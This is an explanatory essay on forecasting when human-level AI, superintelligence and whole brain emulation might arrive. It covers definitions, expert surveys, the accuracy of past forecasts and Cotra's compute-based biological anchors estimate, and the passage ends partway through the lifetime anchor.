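# When superhuman AI and whole brain emulation might arrive: forecasting methods, evidence and the case for AI as an ordinary technology

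## What exactly is being forecast?

Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate when machines will match people at intellectual work and when they will surpass them. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will arrive, best given as a probability for each year. A smaller group asks whether and when anyone could run a human brain as a computer program, which is called whole brain emulation.

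Published forecasts for human-level AI range from the next year or two to well past 2100. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about how the technology will develop, but much of it comes from people forecasting different events under the same name.

### Existence, use and transformation

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the American policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three events that forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists once a single system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. It is in use once widely used products and working routines include it. It has begun to transform society once its effects show up in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed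 and checked the work.)

Decades can separate these events. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electrical equipment did, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so the old lag is at best a loose guide. But the distinction holds however long the lag is. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, because one is forecasting a capability and the other its consequences.

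### The targets

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest term in use. It usually means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Sarma and colleagues prefer a similar concept, systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, but concede that "most" is vague. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, requires AGI to meet four conditions, including general robotic abilities. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues treated AGI as a matter of degree. They scored systems on ten mental abilities taken from a theory of human cognition, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

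In the large recent surveys of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, used the same term for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much easier standard to meet. Anyone comparing HLMI dates across surveys has to check which wording the respondents saw.

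Full automation of labour, also a survey term, is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Researchers who answered both questions in 2023 put it 69 years later than HLMI, although the two seem similar because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as also requiring economic deployment, but the definition concerns only what machines could do.

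Transformative AI is instead defined by its effect. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

Superintelligence lies beyond all the human benchmarks. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in almost every field, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. He left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they achieve things no individual could, they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

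Whole brain emulation is a method as well as a level of ability. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe it as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original when run on suitable hardware. The model has to reproduce the brain's internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour.

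A hypothetical AI system, Ledger, shows how far apart these targets are. A company finishes it in 2029 and lets forty customers try it. Ledger writes software, drafts contracts, keeps accounts and reads medical scans better than a typical professional. It cannot control a robot, the best specialists in each field still outperform it, and it costs more than a person for some long jobs.

| Target | Does Ledger meet it? | Why |
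|---|---|---|
| AGI, as most cognitive work | Yes | It beats the typical professional at most desk work |
| AGI, on Metaculus's conditions | No | It has no robotic abilities |
| HLMI, as every task | No | It cannot lay a brick, and some of its desk work costs too much |
| Full automation of labour | No | Roofers and nurses have nothing to fear from it |
| Transformative AI | No | Forty trial customers do not move economic growth |
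| Superintelligence | No | The best human specialists are still better |
| Whole brain emulation | No | Nobody scanned a brain to make it |

If a newspaper reported in 2029 that AGI had arrived, that report alone would give a forecaster who had predicted HLMI in 2045 no reason to change the date, because the two terms can mean different things.

The targets cannot be ranked neatly by difficulty either. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that Metaculus's conditions are too strict in one way and too lax in another. They are too strict because they require robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, and too lax because they don't test whether a system can pursue a goal over a long period or have new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet all the conditions and still be useless for most remote jobs. Ledger has the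 opposite profile, as it could be useful for those jobs without meeting all the conditions.

### How to read a forecast

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. The full forecast is a probability distribution, which assigns some chance to the event happening in 2027, some to 2028 and so on, with the remainder for "after 2100" and "never". Adding up the chances year by year gives the probability that the event will have happened by a given date. The median is the year in which this running total reaches 50 per cent. Someone whose median is 2040 thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in that year.

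These distributions are usually lopsided, with a long tail of late dates, because an unforeseen obstacle can delay a technology for generations but nothing can arrive earlier than now. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, according to 80,000 Hours, the typical respondent gave HLMI a 25 per cent chance by the early 2030s and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The first quarter of the probability therefore covered about a decade, and the second about fifteen years. The long tail is a good reason to quote medians rather than averages, since a person who gives even a 5 per cent chance to "never" has a median arrival date but no average one.

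Two people can give the same median and disagree about nearly everything else. Suppose that at the end of 2026 Ruth and Karim both give the end of 2041 as their median for AGI. Ruth thinks AGI needs only one more idea, which somebody could have at any time. She puts the chance of AGI arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already arrived, at about 4.5 per cent. Karim expects a long engineering programme with few surprises, and his probabilities form a bell curve centred on the end of 2041 with a standard deviation of four years.

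For Ruth, the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 is 1 − 0.955⁵, or about 21 per cent. For Karim, it is about 0.6 per cent, because that date lies two and a half standard deviations before the centre of his curve. Ruth therefore has a reason to prepare now that Karim lacks. But she also leaves a 25 per cent chance that AGI will still not have arrived by the end of 2056, which Karim almost rules out.

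They will also react differently to an uneventful five years. If 2031 ends without AGI, Ruth's median moves to 2046 because she thinks the search is no further along, while Karim's stays the same. A forecast date that keeps moving later can therefore come from consistent beliefs like Ruth's as well as from wishful thinking.

Some forecasts are conditional, meaning they hold only if something else is true. A forecaster might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 70 per cent and add that, if it does come by then, the median year is 2050. Her probability of AGI by 2050 is then half of 70 per cent, or 35 per cent, and her unconditional median falls well after 2050. If she gave AGI only a 45 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, she could still report a conditional median of 2050, but her unconditional median would fall after 2100 or not exist at all. Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore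 makes AGI seem likely much sooner than she believes. Many other forecasts depend on conditions that their headlines omit. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, largely assume that investment and technical improvement will continue, and they note that a slump like those AI research has been through before would change their forecast.

### From ultraintelligent machines to brain emulation

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea of superhuman AI in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, could design better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. An "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the core of this argument at length. Good thought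 it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but his argument doesn't imply a date.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast when computer hardware would match the human brain. In the early 1970s his adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec, who was struggling to make a computer see, concluded that the machines were far too slow. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated the computing power needed by starting with the retina. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about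 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. From the trend in prices, Moravec expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

Moravec's own record shows how uncertain such figures are. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his first estimate for the brain was 10¹² operations a second, a hundred times lower than his later one. In 1974 he thought computers could reach that speed within ten years, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. The forecast was conditional on that effort, which nobody funded.

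The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar estimate by counting connections. *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. This gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which Kurzweil expected a personal computer to match in 2012. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge relied on the same hardware trend in 1993 when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good's date has passed, and Vinge's range ends in four years.

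These writers treated AI and brain emulation as almost the same forecast, because both needed a computer as powerful as a brain and software derived from neuroscience. Kurzweil wrote that brain scans could be used to learn the general wiring of each region and design similar artificial networks, or, with more difficulty, to copy one person's whole brain, including memories. Bostrom likewise combined estimates of the brain's computing power, the hardware trend and software modelled on the brain to argue that superintelligence would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. An emulation might even become superhuman just by running faster. Vinge called a sped-up human-equivalent mind "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it would amount to much compared with a qualitatively better mind.

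The 2008 roadmap treated emulation as an engineering project in its own right. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation requires a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, but relatively little understanding of how a brain produces intelligence. The project therefore needs better scanning, better interpretation of the scans and larger simulations, and progress on each can be measured. They wrote that AI had no clear metric of how far off success was. They also listed the risk that AI would overtake emulation among the uncertainties.

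AI then advanced without a map of the brain. In 1998 Bostrom had judged that backpropagation, which trains artificial neural networks by correcting their errors, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled poorly. He looked to biology for a better method. But developers later used backpropagation, with far more data and computing power, to train today's large language models. After that, forecasters could infer little about progress in emulation from progress in AI, or the reverse. AI forecasters now use the brain mainly to estimate how much calculation human-level thought requires.

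### Three views

Some forecasters expect superhuman AI within about a decade. They think more computing power, more data and AI's growing help with AI research will be enough, without any fundamentally new idea. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

Others expect it much later, because they believe that present methods lack something essential. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, holds that language models have no adequate model of the world and cannot plan. Dates in this camp range from the 2030s to the second half of the century, and the camp differs less sharply from the optimists than the rhetoric suggests. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and added that it could take much longer. Much of his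 disagreement with Amodei is about how likely those later dates are.

Others regard AI as an important but ordinary technology, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. People who hold this view expect factories, regulators, professions and the slow reorganisation of firms to determine how fast AI changes the economy, as they did with electricity. That is a separate question from when AI will reach a given capability. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a person can expect very capable systems soon and still expect the economy to change slowly. A machine that outdid every expert in the laboratory would do much to settle the disagreement between Amodei and LeCun, but it would not show how quickly hospitals, courts and building firms would change the way they work.

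## What do experts and forecasters predict, and how well have they done?

The most direct way to predict when human-level AI will arrive is to ask people what they expect. AI researchers, practised forecasters and members of the public have all answered such questions, and the heads of AI companies often volunteer dates. People can weigh evidence that no formula includes, but nobody can check how they reached their judgements. Readers therefore have to judge these forecasts by whether people give the same answer when the question changes slightly, and by how their earlier answers turned out.

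### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The group invited researchers who had published in the previous year at leading AI venues (two in 2022, six in 2023) and paid those who took part. Respondents know the technology, but few forecast regularly, and only 7.6 per cent said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

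Each respondent gives three points on a curve showing the probability of HLMI over time. The survey asks half of them how many years it will take for that probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and asks the other half for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both wordings trace the same curve, and about 1,700 people are split between them at random, so the answers should agree.

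They don't. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. Among those who filled in years, the median answer for a 50 per cent chance was 20 years. Among those who filled in probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was only 30 per cent, and it took 40 years to reach 50. A change of wording that ought to make no difference had doubled the wait. Grace and colleagues found the same tendency in every round they compared, and their fitted curves for 2023 put the two dates 17 and 34 years away. (Sarma and colleagues say that such effects shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, which is slightly too low for this survey.)

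To turn these answers into a single date, Grace and colleagues first fit a smooth curve to each person's answers. They use the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at the present and tail off slowly into the future. A gamma curve's shape depends on only two numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's points but usually only near the third. Some of the misses are large. For example, one researcher gave an event a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98 per cent. Adamczewski tried other families of curve, including one that passes through all three points, and the overall result hardly changed.

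Grace and colleagues then average everyone's probabilities for each year and publish the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 45 and 10 per cent. The average is 50, so 2047 becomes the group's date, although none of the three put the chance at 50 per cent. The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts shows only how precisely the sample measures the average, though readers can mistake it for the range of opinion. Adamczewski found that a band wide enough to hold 95 per cent of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

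The four rounds produced these dates:

| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), though it lists the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, a year earlier than the date in the journal paper. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Its researchers think the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies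 now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find participants.

Survey respondents in 2016 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years, and by the end of 2024 respondents expected it in 18. About three quarters of that drop came after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The predicted date itself moved one year earlier between the first two surveys, thirteen years earlier in the next, and five years earlier in the last.

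The thirteen-year jump is hard to reconcile with researchers' forecasts for nearer milestones. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, including folding laundry and replicating a machine-learning paper. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. A general speed-up accounts for part of the difference, because it shortens long waits by more years than short ones. If every wait shrank by a fifth, a task five years off would come one year sooner, and HLMI, 38 years off in the 2022 survey, would come seven or eight years sooner. The rest of the shift looks more like a change in general confidence than a conclusion researchers drew from particular tasks.

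Low response rates are a more familiar worry. About 17 per cent of those invited replied in 2022, 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. People who care about superhuman AI might be keener to answer, so Grace and colleagues kept the subject vague in their invitations. Where they could compare respondents with non-respondents, they found no bias large enough to matter much. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. She seems to be right about response bias, since only one respondent in thirteen had thought hard about the question, too few for this to be a sample of enthusiasts. But this also means that most of the dates are quick guesses by people who had no settled view beforehand.

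### All tasks or all occupations?

In every round, respondents have put full automation at least 56 years after HLMI, as the table's last column shows. This gap is stranger than the effect of fixed years and fixed probabilities, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so full automation should come soon after HLMI.

80,000 Hours suggests one explanation, which is that respondents imagine jobs in which customers will always want a person, such as the priesthood. But those respondents would have to have missed the instructions, because both definitions tell them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

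Another difference is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may therefore allow for a war or an economic collapse when they predict full automation, but not when they predict HLMI. This can't explain much of the gap unless researchers are very pessimistic. In the 2023 results, HLMI has a 50 per cent chance by 2047 if science continues undisturbed, while full automation has only a 20 per cent chance by 2051. If the two are really one event, respondents must put the chance of undisturbed science until then at 40 per cent or less, which means they think a major disruption before mid-century is more likely than not.

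The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation for the later date. Before respondents estimate when full automation will arrive, they estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers will be automated, and then think of an occupation that will be among the last. Thinking about such an occupation may alert them to obstacles they overlook when asked about "every task", in which case the later date is the more thoughtful one. Or they may simply carry a late date over from one answer to the next, which would make the later date an accident of the questionnaire.

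Taken literally, the two dates imply that people will keep their jobs for several generations after AI can do everything better than they can. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect this. It is much more likely that the respondents never compared their two answers.

Grace and colleagues made another estimate that might help decide between the two dates. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. On that assumption, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for full automation. This gives some support to the earlier date, but HLMI would arrive only once the slowest area reached human level, and the estimate is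 for the median area.

Adamczewski prefers to treat the two questions as different wordings of the same one and pool the answers, which gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. His reason is that pooling prevents selective quotation. Of seven academic articles he found that quoted the 2023 dates, six gave only the earlier HLMI date, one gave both and none gave only the date for full automation. But 2073 is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, and there is no particular reason to think their errors cancel out.

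His work on the spread of answers is more useful than the pooled date. The middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 anything from a 1 per cent to a 60 per cent chance. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, a large group gave a probability close to zero and another gave one close to certainty, so a date of 2116 represents almost nobody's view. The surveys do show that a substantial share of working AI researchers consider something like HLMI a real possibility within twenty years, but they don't establish a date that the profession would stick to if the question were worded differently.

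### Panels, crowds and company heads

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of specialists and a group of superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests on politics and economics. Its survey of April and May 2026 used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

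The experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent that it will arrive by then, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance only some years later. This is later than the HLMI date of 2042 from the AI Impacts survey, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes, and the panel answered sixteen months later, after a period of rapid progress. The forecasts probably differ because the two organisations asked different people, which can apparently move the date by a decade on its own.

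Some of the panel's questions also need careful reading because, for events without a clear test, the institute asks panellists to predict what the panel itself will later say. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, records a correction to one such result, made after a critic pointed out the problem. The average expert thought that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, but the institute first reported this as a 23 per cent probability of the scenario. The two can be very different. One expert might give that figure because they are sure that exactly 23 per cent of colleagues will choose "rapid", and therefore that most will not. Another might give it because they think there is a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose it.

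The panel's shorter-range forecasts show how its members expect AI to progress towards 2050. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. It calls this the system's time horizon. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave an even chance of eight hours by 2030. Each step multiplies the horizon by about 2.3, but experts allowed eight months for the first and at least three years for the second. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028. The experts' slower forecast would be consistent if they expected a serious obstacle around 2027. Panellists may also have extended the current trend for a few months and then relied on a general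 sense that progress takes time.

Metaculus's long-running question on AGI sets four unusually specific conditions that a single system must meet. It must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it and can send text, images and sound. It must assemble a complicated model car, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions. It must average at least 90 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, and score at least 75 per cent in each subject. It must also solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level exercises in APPS, a collection of programming problems, at the first attempt.

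In 2020 the median forecast on this question was about fifty years away. By 2023 it was 2039 and by 2025 it was 2031, according to Grace and colleagues. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033, each two years later than a year before. By late July the median had moved slightly earlier, to October 2032. So not every forecast has moved steadily earlier, though a reader who saw only the figures from 2020 to 2025 might have expected this one to. The forecasters are volunteers, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the question attracts people already strongly interested in AI.

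Even among forecasters with excellent records, those with a strong interest in AI expect AGI much sooner. In 2022, 33 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048, on the Metaculus definition. A year later Samotsvety, a small group of very successful forecasters who had studied AI closely, gave about a 28 per cent chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and explains some of the eighteen-year gap. But Samotsvety's members had chosen to work on AI, and people who expect little from a technology seldom choose to study it, so we can't tell from the two forecasts how much of the difference comes from knowledge of AI and how much from who chooses to study it.

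The same problem is worse with the heads of AI companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected very powerful systems within two or three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI was probably three to five years away. The window in Amodei's January 2026 forecast of Nobel-level models ends at the start of 2028. These people see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to build. They also need investors to believe that the spending will pay off, and someone who thought AGI was fifty years away would be unlikely to found such a company or rise to the top of it. 80,000 Hours judges that they were too optimistic in the past but closer than most other groups on recent progress, and guesses that they are wrong by a few years. That is plausible, but the executives rarely define "AGI" precisely enough in these interviews to check later whether the forecast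 came true.

In the most recent poll, in October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written or contributed to AI papers, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. On that description, 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five, a total of 66 per cent. Yet 52.4 per cent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent of the sample must either expect that breakthrough within five years or have given inconsistent answers. A poll of 103 people can't show what the field believes, but since about a fifth of them think AGI already exists, their disagreement about when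 it will arrive is partly about what the term means.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The oldest evidence on forecasters' accuracy is discouraging. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the mid-twentieth century. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. People predicted this in every period, including periods whose deadlines have long passed, and experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'.

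The latest AI Impacts date was 18 years away when researchers gave it, which is inside Armstrong and Sotala's range, so a sceptic can fairly say that people always predict about this far ahead. But a habit of saying "about twenty years" doesn't explain why the same kind of researcher said forty-five in 2016. The HLMI date has become nineteen years earlier since then, whereas the dates Armstrong and Sotala collected stayed about as far off as the years went by. This change doesn't show that the new date is right.

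On narrower questions, by contrast, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. In 2022 AI researchers expected systems to write simple Python programs from a specification in about 2027, and a year later they said 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks systems could arguably do this in 2023 and certainly could by 2024. The 2022 tournament is a cleaner test, because its participants attached probabilities to specific results. Superforecasters gave on average a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the tournament's specialists gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The superforecasters also underestimated how fast developers would increase training compute. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median forecast of 14 per cent for the hard problems in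 LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, and the best system scored 33 per cent.

Researchers haven't underestimated progress on everything. Of the 18 task forecasts that Grace and colleagues could compare with those from 2016, respondents had moved 15 later, so either the earlier group expected many milestones too soon or the later group had become too cautious. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly test scores would rise and overestimate how quickly general human-level ability would arrive. Both errors are possible because a system can learn to pass an exam long before it can do the job the exam is meant to prepare people for. A forecaster's excessive caution about benchmarks is therefore not enough reason to move their AGI date earlier.

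Ideally, we would find out who forecasts well and listen to them. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about 80 per cent of the events they give an 80 per cent chance should happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who gives every day a 30 per cent chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. A good forecaster must also give high probabilities to the things that happen and low ones to those that don't.

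Measuring either quality takes many resolved questions. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80 per cent to each of a hundred independent events, the number that happen will usually fall between about 72 and 88, so a result of 60 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The arrival of AGI will supply only one result. Suppose one person gives it a 60 per cent chance by 2035 and another gives it 30. If it arrives in 2034, the outcome favours the first forecaster by two to one. If 2035 passes without it, the outcome favours the second by seven to four. Neither outcome would be strong evidence of which forecaster had better judgement, and both would come too late to help anyone choose between their forecasts.

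Forecasting contests get round this by asking about many events in the next few months or years, but success on those questions may not carry over to long-range forecasts about AI. Election forecasters can look up how often incumbents win, but there are no past cases of machines overtaking the species that built them. A small error in an assumed growth rate hardly affects a forecast for next year but can ruin one for 2045. Questions about AI also aren't independent tests. A single surprise, such as the success of language models, pushes dozens of results in the same direction, so a forecaster can do well on many questions by getting that one thing right.

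The best direct evidence comes from *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field. It compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those with later dates predicted 2025's developments slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the year's results give almost no reason to prefer either group's dates.

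Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was about 2031 at the time, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Two such people can predict nearly the same benchmark scores for next year and still disagree completely about what those scores will lead to. To learn which of them is right before AGI arrives, one would have to ask about consequences, such as how much faster an AI laboratory works once its models have passed the tests, or how many long projects the models can finish without help.

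## Can a date be worked out from computing power or from base rates?

A forecaster who distrusts expert judgement can try to calculate a date instead. One way is to estimate how much computing power a system would need and when somebody could afford it. Another is to estimate how often ambitious research programmes succeed after a given number of years, without considering how AI works. Both methods still depend on judgement, but they express it as separate numbers that a critic can find and change.

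Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate from computing power in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She assumed that transformative AI (TAI) would be a single trained model, run in many copies. She treated compute, the total amount of calculation, as the main obstacle. For each future year, she compared the compute needed to train such a model with the compute a project could afford to buy. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing her work, she warned that many of the numbers were still changing.

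### From a brain to a training run

The calculation starts with the brain's computing speed, which Cotra took from a colleague's report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, including Moravec's scaling up from the retina. He measured speed in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, where each operation is one simple arithmetic step. He put most trust in estimates of the speed needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to match its performance, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

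Computers of that speed were already affordable in 2020. A graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so ten of them would match Carlsmith's central figure. But developers must first train a system, which means running it over and over. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took a billion times as much to train.

Cotra therefore needed a figure for training. She took six from biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI lists the median for each, assuming the algorithms of 2020:

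| Anchor | What Cotra assumed training would resemble | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as fast as a brain, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 65% for all three networks |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
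| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | |
| Genome | A network as fast as a brain, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that all six are far too low.

Cotra gives most of the weight to the network anchors. She raised the estimate of the brain's speed tenfold, to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, to allow for algorithms less efficient than the brain. She estimated that a network running at that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and would need about 10¹³ pieces of training data. If each piece takes one second to process at that speed, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³, or 10²⁹ FLOP. Her full distributions centre on 10³⁰ FLOP, ten times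 as much.

How long a piece lasts depends on what she called the effective horizon, which is how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. (This is different from METR's time horizon.) A second may be enough for guessing the next word, while learning to run a research programme might take years per lesson. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the medium range is about 3 × 10⁴ seconds, or nine hours. Multiplying that by 10³⁰ gives the 3 × 10³⁴ in the table.

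Cotra then projected what a project could afford. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.

A simplified calculation shows how these trends produce a date. A million dollars bought about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. On her trends, a billion dollars buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Better algorithms make that equivalent to about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor is about 19 million times larger, or about 24 doublings. Cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms together provide 1.3 doublings a year, so the training run becomes affordable in about 2044.

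Cotra's full model gave a later median, 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She let the trends level off eventually, and she put more than a third of her weight on larger anchors or on the possibility that none of the anchors was large enough. The model gave an 8 per cent chance that somebody could afford the training run for transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Cotra thought these figures overstated the chance of transformative AI itself in the first few years, when a shortage of data or slow testing might delay a project, and understated it later, when researchers would probably have found a cheaper route.

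### A lifetime's computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32. Google's language model PaLM, released in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) puts recent growth in training compute at 3.6-fold a year. If the largest runs have kept growing at that rate since PaLM, they now use around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 400 times the lifetime figure.

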